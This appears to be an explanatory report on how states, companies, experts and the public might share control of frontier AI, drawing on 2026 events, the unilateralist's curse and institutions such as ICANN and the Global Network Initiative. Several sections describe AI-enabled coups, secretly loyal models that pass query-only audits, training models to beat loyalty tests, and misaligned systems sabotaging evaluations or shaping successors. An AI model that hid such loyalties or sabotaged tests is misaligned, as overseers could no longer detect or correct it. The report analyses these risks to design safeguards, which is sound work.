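# Multi-party governance of frontier AI: how several parties might share control of the most capable systems

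## What it means to share control of frontier AI

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, released or not. A few companies, most of them American, build it and decide what happens to it, and in 2026 the US government began to take part in some of those decisions. Multi-party governance covers proposals to spread these decisions more widely among states, companies, independent experts and the public. The stronger proposals aim for shared control, in which no party can make certain decisions about a frontier system alone.

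An episode in December 2026 shows how few parties take part in controlling frontier AI today. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with its rival OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers.

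So two companies and one government decided what everyone else would learn. Three days earlier, US cybersecurity agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected systems or said whether the flaws weaken or break them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Banks and website operators outside the consultation had to guess, as did investors. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared that week (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The companies named no legislature, foreign government or outside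 cryptographer as a party to the consultation.

The argument for secrecy was good, since a published attack helps attackers until defenders have switched systems. Anthropic had been open when less was at stake. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in production. Publishing in July and withholding in December may both have been right. But Anthropic made the first decision alone and the second with a rival and one government, and the people who depend on the cryptography had no say in either.

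### Models, weights and compute

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the numbers until the model's answers improve. The chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, and serving it to millions of people takes a great deal more.

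Weights matter for control because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without asking its maker. Many developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests. They can then refuse a customer, change the model's behaviour or withdraw it. Other developers publish the weights of some models ("open-weight" models) and cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

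Which models count as frontier AI changes over time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses a definition that requires a frontier model to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model can lose its frontier status when more capable ones appear. The article puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead and also lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some governance proposals address a future stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do.

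### Who decides now

Two or more parties could in principle share at least six decisions about a frontier model: whether to start training it, whether to use it inside the company, whether to release it, who gets the weights, what rules of conduct it follows, and when to shut it down in an emergency.

The developer's management decides on training, and in the United States no federal authority has to approve a run. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, states that it does not create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing new models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published the same day, says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", but it gives nobody the power to delay a training run.

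Internal use is the least visible of the six. The cryptographic weaknesses turned up in models that the public had never seen, and a company can use such a model on its own code and research for months. OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine "highly capable internal deployments" periodically, partly because policymakers have little insight into how much AI is already speeding up AI development. In a first, voluntary step, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by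 the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Control over release has shifted most. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a marked ability to attack software. It withheld the model from the general public but gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software.

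The government responded with the June order, which has the director of the NSA use classified tests of hacking ability to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the federal government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model, and may choose those partners together with the government. The arrangement is formally voluntary. The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to partners, so there is no date to count from if a company intends to keep a model in-house.

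Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic cut off everyone's access that night. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported in July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

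The Center for American Progress, a think tank and a sharp critic of the administration, argues that this amounts to a licence. Its best evidence is OpenAI's own announcement that the government had asked for the delay. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that a mandatory permit would need a statutory basis and that courts would quickly thwart one without it. The two positions are compatible, because the government pressed Anthropic through export controls, a power the Commerce Department already had, and OpenAI complied with a request two weeks after watching a competitor lose its product overnight. Still, two interventions in one month are weak evidence of a settled system. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the pattern a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which seems a better description of June.

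The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that it had still not published the text, which left unclear even which models the framework covers. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.) In September, OpenAI said that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how much it shaped later decisions like this one.

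Developers also decide who gets the weights, by publishing or guarding them. The executive order provides for government access to models, under confidentiality and security conditions, but the word "weights" does not appear in it. Testing a model is very different from possessing it, because a tester who sends requests to a company's server depends on the company's cooperation, while a holder of the weights does not.

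Developers also write the rules of conduct for their models, in documents they call specifications or constitutions, and train the models to follow them. Government has some influence here as a customer. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions an existing executive order that requires AI systems in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could go further and secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. It gives no example of this happening, but outsiders could not rule it out under an unpublished framework.

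In an emergency, the company that hosts a model can switch it off, and in June the US government showed that it can force a company to do so within a day. The government's power came from trade rules that were not designed for this purpose. Despite its criticism, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the company nor the government can shut down every copy.

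### From advice to joint ownership

An outside body can have a little or a lot of power over any of these decisions. At the weak end, it gives advice, the role OpenAI's blueprint would assign to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office. The most capable models would have to be evaluated by CAISI before public release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block anything. If CAISI ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

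A standards body also writes the requirements that developers have to meet. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed one that industry would fund and government would oversee, starting with voluntary reviews. It would be modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares the plan with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency that can block a release outright, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. This would be close to a licensing power, since developers could not release a model until the agency agreed.

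Under a veto, the developer may go ahead unless another party objects. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic had the effect of a veto, although it came after release. A veto differs from a licence in what happens when the overseer does nothing. A slow or understaffed agency holds developers up under a licence but lets them proceed under a veto. OpenAI's proposal also lets developers proceed if the overseer misses its deadline, and it gives the overseer no veto to use before then.

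Under joint ownership, the parties pay for the system and make the main decisions about it through a common board, so there is no separate developer to oversee. One proposal is to build AGI this way, in a project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member countries' votes were weighted by their investment.

Only some of these arrangements are shared control in the strict sense. A licence or a veto prevents a developer from releasing its model alone, but a developer that has heard CAISI's advice or failed a voluntary review can still do so. Descriptions of the proposals tend to obscure this difference. The Next Web reported that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want a single body that can restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's blueprint from a few weeks earlier, which leaves the final decision on deployment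 to the developer. Either Altman had changed his position or the three agreed on less than the report suggested.

### States alone, or states with others

Governments are one set of parties that could share control. Their long-established form of cooperation is multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their conduct under general principles that apply to all of them. Many proposals for AI copy an existing multilateral body. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses science for governments; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; and CERN, the physics laboratory that its member states fund together. One survey that Natorski cites counted 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Altman also proposes copying an existing body,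 with an IAEA-style forum that would use access to models and markets as leverage over countries.

Multi-stakeholder governance adds seats for parties other than states, such as companies, researchers and civil society groups, but a seat may give them less influence than it seems to. Natorski studied AI talks in the United Nations system and elsewhere up to mid-2025 and found that many non-state actors took part, while states kept the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out agreements. However, those talks mostly produced non-binding commitments, and the states in them did not own the technology. Companies hold the weights of frontier models and run the data centres, so a treaty body of states would need firms to carry out decisions that those firms may have had no vote on.

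The December decision on cryptography fits neither form. One state and two companies took part, and the state had no published procedure for consulting the companies. Including the government brought in a party with a public mandate, but also with its own uses for the technology. Forethought points out that the US government will deploy frontier AI in the military, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where existing checks are weak. Legislatures often lack access, and companies often cannot see what the government does with their models because the contracts forbid them to keep the data. For any future project under government control, Forethought suggests a multi-stakeholder board, mandatory outside audits and an expiry date on the project's powers.

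## Why requiring several parties to agree might reduce risk

Adding parties to a decision makes it slower and costs money. People who favour shared control give two main safety reasons for accepting the delay and expense. First, a person who wanted to use frontier AI to seize power would need someone else's consent. Second, other people would have a chance to catch a developer's mistake before a harmful model is released.

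### Preventing a seizure of power

The most detailed account of the power problem is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and civil servants, who can stall or leak. AI that could do their jobs would remove that dependence. The report considers systems that outperform top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons development, and describes three ways a small group could use them to seize power: making AI openly loyal to one leader, building in a secret loyalty, or keeping the best capabilities to themselves. Requiring a second person's approval would help most against open loyalty, less against exclusive access and very little against secret loyalty.

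Suppose a head of state replaces soldiers with robots that obey only the commander-in-chief. A Forethought report suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several senior officials have approved, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. One person could then no longer command the robots alone. But this kind of leader acts openly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a co-author of the report, pointed out that programming military robots to follow the president might be completely legal under current law. A president who can dismiss the other officials, or rewrite the rule that requires their approval, in effect still has sole control. Changing the rule must therefore require the same approvals as giving the order.

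In the exclusive access scenario, a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or hack, without needing a robot army. Forethought's remedies include requiring several people to approve the use of a model without its safety restrictions, and requiring more sign-offs for research that uses a lot of compute. These approvals work if the co-signers know that the system exists and understand what they are approving. Someone with much weaker AI might sign off on a request whose purpose they cannot see, so Forethought also wants several independent parties to have access to the capabilities themselves.

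Requiring a second party to approve a model does not by itself protect against secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The second party approves such a model because it passes their tests. Researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and auditors who only send the model questions fail to find them. A chief executive whose company is largely automated could also order its AI systems to build the loyalty into each new generation of models.

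Shared control helps here only if it also covers training. Forethought wants different teams to run different stages of development, more than one person to review all the code, and auditors to see the model's internals and training data. Davidson adds that the people who train a model should not be able to see the tests for hidden loyalties, because they could otherwise train the model to pass them. He also suggests that two companies' separately trained systems audit each other, or that one company's system control a robot while another's can shut it down.

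These risks are hard to estimate. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that three conditions must hold at once before a secret loyalty is both trainable and capable of catastrophic harm. Davidson thinks companies might also hesitate to train one because a better test of the stored weights could expose them years later. That is a good reason for an outside party to keep the training records, where the company cannot delete them. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% but called the number "very made up".

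Still, one of the conditions Forethought worries about, AI replacing staff, is well under way inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still make the big go/no-go decisions, but an employee who might once have noticed tampering now sees a much smaller share of the work.

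A committee that controls AI could also abuse that control. Forethought warns against training widely used, superhuman AI to defer completely to a committee, because the committee could then stage a coup itself. Courts lack that power today because soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that announced it was taking over the government.

According to research on coups, rulers who divide armed force among rival units are harder to overthrow. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on this research to argue that dividing control over AI helps only if no single coalition can disable every way of regaining control. For example, if a court, a regulator and a company's board can each order a shutdown, but all of them need the same cloud provider to carry it out, that provider alone can block all three.

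### Catching mistakes

A decision made by one party alone can go badly even if nobody is seeking power. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". They became the country's most reviled pest. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but only one had to think it was a good idea for it to happen.

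*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when each of several parties can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Harmful steps then happen too often, even if all the parties mean well and their estimates are right on average. If each of N parties independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

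Suppose five developers can each release a model that would do serious harm, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%, compared with 10% if there were only one developer.

Now suppose a release needs the approval of three reviewers who are worse judges than the developers, each approving a harmful model with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all three approve a harmful model with probability 0.2^3, or 0.8%.

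This comparison overstates the benefit of review, because it assumes that every developer has to go through the reviewers. If only one of the five submits to the panel, the chance of a wrong release falls from 41% to about 35%. A company's own careful board therefore does little to reduce the overall risk, unless its model is the only one that could do the damage. Reducing the risk much further requires the other developers to join, which depends on trust.

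The assumption of independent errors matters even more. If there is a 10% chance of a blind spot that makes all three reviewers approve, the probability of a wrong approval rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot lowers this only to 10.1%, while halving the chance of the blind spot lowers it to 5.8%. So once a few reviewers are in place, it is better to add one who works differently than another who works the same way.

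The 10% is an illustration, but organisations do share blind spots. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Three organisations relying on those tests would probably all have made the same mistake. They might also use the same AI systems to help with the testing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, and warns of failures that affect many organisations at once. The openness that *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* recommends is a partial remedy. Outside scientists could do research on the latest models and criticise the developer's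 safety case, while the weights are kept from terrorists.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse depends on how the parties reason, and that people wrongly treat it as a flaw in all collective action. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree, and calculate how much more cautious a party should be if it knows others face the same choice. In their example, two parties should each require an estimated benefit of at least 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the typical size of an error in the estimate, and four parties should each require about 1. This approach doesn't need an oversight body, but each party must know roughly how many others there are and expect them to be equally cautious, which would be difficult for competing developers.

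*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues more broadly that acting without society's consent has been beneficial on the whole. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar worry, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. A rule requiring three parties to approve a release also need not stop an employee from reporting that a company has broken the rule. Forethought wants strong protection for whistleblowers as well as shared decisions.

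### Deadlock and the default outcome

Requiring agreement also blocks good decisions. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared an organisation in which either of two people can approve a project with one in which both must. The first accepts more bad projects and the second rejects more good ones. Requiring both is better when

α·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂)

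Here α is the share of projects that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good project, x₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a reviewer approves a good and a bad project. The formula tests whether the projects on which the two reviewers disagree are worth doing on average. Suppose nine in ten proposed releases are good, and reviewers approve good ones with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.2. Requiring both approvals is then worthwhile if the loss from a bad release is more than about five times the gain from a good one. That may not be true of a routine update, but it would easily be true of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

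Requiring every party to agree can also block safety measures that need the body's approval, such as a shutdown or an urgent repair. If each of three parties approves a needed measure with probability 0.9, and all must agree, it passes only 73% of the time. Looser rules make needed measures more likely to pass, but they also make harmful releases more likely, as the following figures show (all figures here assume independent judgments).

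| Rule for three parties | Harmful release approved, if each wrongly approves with probability 0.2 | Needed safety measure adopted, if each approves with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can approve | 49% | 99.9% |
| Two of three must approve | 10% | 97% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 73% |

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) describes the same trade-off for committees in general and mentions the time they take and their delays in reaching agreement. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours such a project but lists bureaucracy and worse decision-making among the main reasons for doubt.

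How much harm a deadlock does depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the body reaches no decision. A deadlock keeps a model unreleased if three parties must agree to release it, but keeps a model running if the same three must agree before a company switches it off. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the default is to go ahead.

The obvious design is to require many approvals to start something dangerous and few to stop it. However, if one party can stop work alone, it might do so by mistake or to extract a concession. If each of three parties independently calls a halt by mistake in one review out of twenty, about 14% of reviews end in a needless halt. The governing body could limit the damage by letting one party order a short pause and requiring a majority to extend it.

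But inaction can be dangerous. If three parties had needed to agree before anyone warned the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses in December, a deadlock would have prevented the warning. The United Nations Security Council has the same problem, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. When Russia and China blocked resolutions on Syria, the war continued. Inaction can also help a coup. In an AXRP interview, Davidson argues that if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter could win.

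Dispersed ownership can also mean that a system keeps running by default. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems that enable authoritarian rule, found that centralised systems suit authoritarian uses partly because fewer institutions can veto them. However, fragmented systems, such as Flock Safety's network of licence-plate readers, are harder to dismantle because no central decision can shut them down.

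For frontier AI, the most important default may be whether the company can keep using a model internally while the parties disagree. A body that votes only on public release can deadlock for months while the company's own agents use the model to help build its successor. The deadlock delays public access but does not address the risks Pistillo and colleagues describe, that a misaligned system sabotages tests or influences the training of the next one.

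### When the parties want the same thing

The calculations above assume that wrong approvals are honest mistakes, but members may also approve a dangerous model because they all gain from it. The company wants revenue, its investors want a return and the government wants a military lead, so a board drawn from all three could favour speed every time. Statistically, a shared incentive works like a shared blind spot. If there is a 30% chance that a rival's launch pushes all three members into approving a harmful model, adding members with the same incentives will not bring the risk below 30%.

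Giving someone a veto does not solve this on its own. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues, with some justification, that AI ethics reviews produce plenty of knowledge about risks but give no one the authority to refuse. It proposes a legally protected veto over transfer or deployment. Its formal argument treats a veto plus a credible risk as enough to prevent abuse, but that holds only if the person with the veto wants to use it.

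The usual argument for requiring several parties to agree is that their interests differ, and this is a good argument when the risk is a seizure of power. A president and a chief executive may both want more power, but each stands to lose badly if the other takes all of it. Forethought uses this reasoning to recommend contracts that give the company and the government each a veto over particularly dangerous projects. It also argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support limits on everyone while no one yet knows who will be in a position to seize power.

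Requiring rivals to agree is a much weaker safeguard against haste than against a takeover. Two rivals who would never let each other take over the country may both be willing to cut testing short, especially if they fear a foreign competitor. A government and a company could also strike a deal in which the government gets loyal AI and the company gets protection from competition. Blocking such decisions requires a member who gains from neither the early release nor the deal.

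A member whose interests differ from the others' would make the body harder to corrupt, but would also disagree with them more often, including about shutdowns that are needed. The more the parties' interests differ, the more often they will fail to agree and the default outcome will apply.

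## Who gets a seat

An oversight body needs at least some members who do not gain from an early release. The candidates are stakeholders, meaning parties with a claim to a say. They may have a claim because the decision affects them, because they contribute money or chips, because they have expertise, or because they could make the arrangement fail by staying out. Each of these criteria produces a different list of members.

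### Four tests for a seat

The all-affected principle has the most obvious democratic appeal of the tests. It holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it, and Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its attraction to this simplicity. National elections fall well short of the principle, because foreigners have no vote on another country's trade or climate policy. The same is true of frontier AI, since people everywhere live with release decisions made by American companies and the US government.

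Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, found that the all-affected principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who belongs to the group. Goodin argued that avoiding this circularity requires including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this reading as the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of a decision-making group.

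Some philosophers try to rank the claims instead. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* counts only effects on people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether an effect has to be actual or whether a probable or possible one is enough. They also argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. Everyone could then be included, but most votes would have almost no weight. Somebody would still have to estimate the effects, and the parties are likely to disagree about those of a new AI model.

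Suppose a company wants to release a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. Under the four tests, the body that decides on the release would have roughly the following members.

| Test | Who would sit on the body | Who would probably have no seat |
|---|---|---|
| Being affected | Hospitals, banks, utilities, software maintainers and the public in every country, through representatives | Almost nobody |
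| Contributing | The developer, its investors, its cloud and chip suppliers | Patients, bank customers, most governments |
| Expertise | Security researchers, independent evaluators, government testing agencies | The public, most organisations that would have to repair their systems |
| Ability to wreck | Rival developers, the US and Chinese governments, large cloud companies | Hospitals, small states, civil society groups |

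The affected parties would not vote as a bloc. A hospital with outdated software would suffer if criminals got the model, while a software maintainer might want the model to find the bugs first. Contributors have money at risk and would take the body seriously, but they all earn more if the model sells. The founding members of a jointly owned AGI project would mostly be contributors. Experts can judge what the model can do, but they have no special authority on how much risk a hospital patient should bear so that a company can ship a product. Many experts also work for the developers.

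It is hard to avoid giving seats to developers that could undermine a review panel's decisions, because the panel does little good if most developers stay out of it. A panel of American companies and agencies could refuse to release a model that can hack into computer systems, and a Chinese developer could then publish a similar one. But giving seats to such developers looks like giving in to extortion, because a company could get one by threatening to publish its weights.

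AI companies disagree about which parties should take part in governing frontier AI. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers. Meta's statement covers cooperation between frontier companies and the US government but does not address international cooperation. Meta also rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead. Anthropic looks for areas of coordination with China, including a treaty to slow down self-improving AI, similar to the Cold War's SALT agreements on nuclear arms. OpenAI would leave child safety, energy and education to the US states and reserve national security and highly technical review for the federal government.

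Choosing participants separately for each question seems better than using one test for every seat. Security experts could establish whether a model can break into a hospital's network, and the people who run hospitals or depend on them could help decide whether to accept the risk. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, from a coalition of campaign groups, proposes a similar division for climate standards, where a majority of participants may not override the best scientific evidence. The two roles would overlap in practice, because an expert who decides what to test for has already decided which harms matter.

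### ICANN and the internet's names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the names and number addresses that let computers find each other online. It is a California nonprofit with no owners or legal members, and five groups hold formal powers over its board. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* explains whom each group represents. The Address Supporting Organization represents the regional registries that hand out number addresses, and the Country Code Names Supporting Organization represents the managers of domains such as .uk. The Generic Names Supporting Organization includes businesses with ICANN contracts and other parties interested in names such as .com. The At-Large Advisory Committee represents individual internet users, and the Governmental Advisory Committee represents governments.

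Each group has one vote, regardless of how many people it represents. The committee for billions of internet users therefore has the same voting power as the organisation for the address registries.

Governments have much less power at ICANN than in a treaty body. Their committee advises the board, which must give reasons if it acts against the advice. According to Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws*, the board needs a vote of at least 60% to reject advice that the governments adopted by full consensus. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11*, part of the plan behind that rule, defines full consensus as general agreement without any formal objection, so a single government can remove the 60% requirement by objecting. The board had rejected government advice even before the rule. BTW Media's *GAC Advice and the Governmental Veto That Is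 Not Called One* cites the board's 2011 decision on .xxx, a domain for pornography, but adds that the burden of formally rejecting advice can influence a decision long before any vote.

The US government had a special position until 2016 because ICANN performed its central registry functions under a contract that the government could choose whether to renew. When the contract ended that autumn, the five groups became ICANN's main overseer through a new association called the Empowered Community. ICANN's *Empowered Community* lists nine powers. The association can reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary changes to the bylaws. It can also remove individual directors or recall the board, and it has rights to inspect and investigate. Changes to the most important bylaws and sales of ICANN's main assets need its approval. It can enforce these powers in court under California law.

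A change to a fundamental bylaw passes if at least three of the five groups support it and no more than one objects. Rejecting a budget or recalling the board requires support from four groups. A group that does not answer counts as abstaining. A budget takes effect unless the groups reject it, while a change to a fundamental bylaw fails without their approval.

In 2026 the users' committee tried to use these powers and failed. On 1 June it petitioned to reject a bylaw change that, as ICANN (2026) staff told the committee's members, would pause ICANN's duty to hold certain reviews of matters such as its own accountability. The committee needed the support of one other group to get a public forum. No group joined, and the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) closed the matter on 9 June. According to feedback in ICANN's *GNSO Council has not supported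 the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*, the intellectual property lawyers and owners within the generic names group had shared the committee's concerns in principle, but most of those who gave a view opposed backing the petition.

Something similar had happened a year earlier, when the users' committee challenged the postponement of an accountability review. The country-code group agreed that the reviews were in trouble but wanted to pause and rethink them before starting another, as Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* reported.

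Domain Incite, a trade news site, is dismissive of the whole arrangement. Its earlier article *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* described the Empowered Community's only real functions up to then as approving board appointments and rubber-stamping the budget. BTW Media replies that unused powers may still deter the board from doing something extreme. That is plausible, but deterrence is hard to observe, and the two failed petitions are easier to interpret. They suggest that the system can stop a board that has alienated nearly everyone but gives a minority acting alone very little power. On an AI body with the same rules, a public representative who objected to releasing the hacking model would need allies among groups with other priorities.

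The procedure is also slow. For a routine change to the fundamental bylaws in 2026, the groups received notice on 11 May, held a forum on 11 June and then had 21 days to vote, according to the transcript (ICANN, 2026). That is about seven weeks, well over the 30-day limit in the White House's June order on frontier AI.

Registries also have a stronger reason to stay in ICANN than AI developers would have to stay in a similar body. Everyone benefits from a single naming system, so a registry that left would mostly hurt itself, while an AI developer that left would keep its model and its customers. AI governance could more easily borrow ICANN's legal arrangement, which gives outsiders enforceable rights over a corporation they do not own.

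### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) shows what can happen when a government with power over the members has no seat. Since 2008 it has worked to protect free expression and privacy in the technology industry. *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013) lists its four constituencies as companies, human rights and press freedom organisations, investors, and academics. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were all members by then.

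GNI checked its corporate members mainly through assessments, in which third parties examined how companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo handled privacy and free expression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had spent two years helping to negotiate GNI's founding principles, regarded the assessments as one of its most significant achievements.

EFF (2013) announced on 10 October that it was leaving. Earlier that year the public had learned about secret National Security Agency programmes, including PRISM, which collected data from internet companies, and BULLRUN, which weakened encryption. EFF objected that the US government had barred the companies from telling other members what it had made them do, though it did not accuse the companies of bad faith. It no longer believed that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover the resulting security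 weaknesses, and it would not sign joint statements on that basis.

More seats for human rights groups would not have solved this, because the secrecy came from outside GNI. An AI oversight body could easily end up in the same position. If one had existed when Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses, a consumer representative on it would have had to either get a security clearance and not tell the people they represent what they learned, or vote without the facts.

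EFF's departure also showed that a group with no money in the project and no control over the technology has modest power to damage it by withdrawing its good name. *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (Labowitz and Posner, 2016) announced another departure that February, and GNI carried on. EFF said that GNI could still be useful as a collaborative project and offered to advise it from outside.

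### Four letters, four groups

GNI now also works on AI. In 2025, GNI and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi launched Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI), a project to give academics and civil society more influence in AI talks. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, by GNI's executive director (Pielemeier, 2026), compares four open letters calling for stronger oversight of AI, including one from MAP-AI.

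*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by November, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society figures signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on companies to give independent evaluators a place inside the firm. Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, two US think tanks, wrote *Trust Needs Evidence*, which covers principles for independent evaluation and shared standards that would make results comparable between countries. Its 141 signatories include some company staff and government representatives.

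The MAP-AI letter, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, has 84 signatories, most of them from the "Global Majority", roughly the countries outside the rich West. They address all stakeholders, not just Washington or the companies. They argue that competition between companies and countries is worsening social and economic inequality and widening gaps in governments' capacity to regulate. They also want companies, civil society, academics and technical experts to jointly develop the frameworks for assessing AI.

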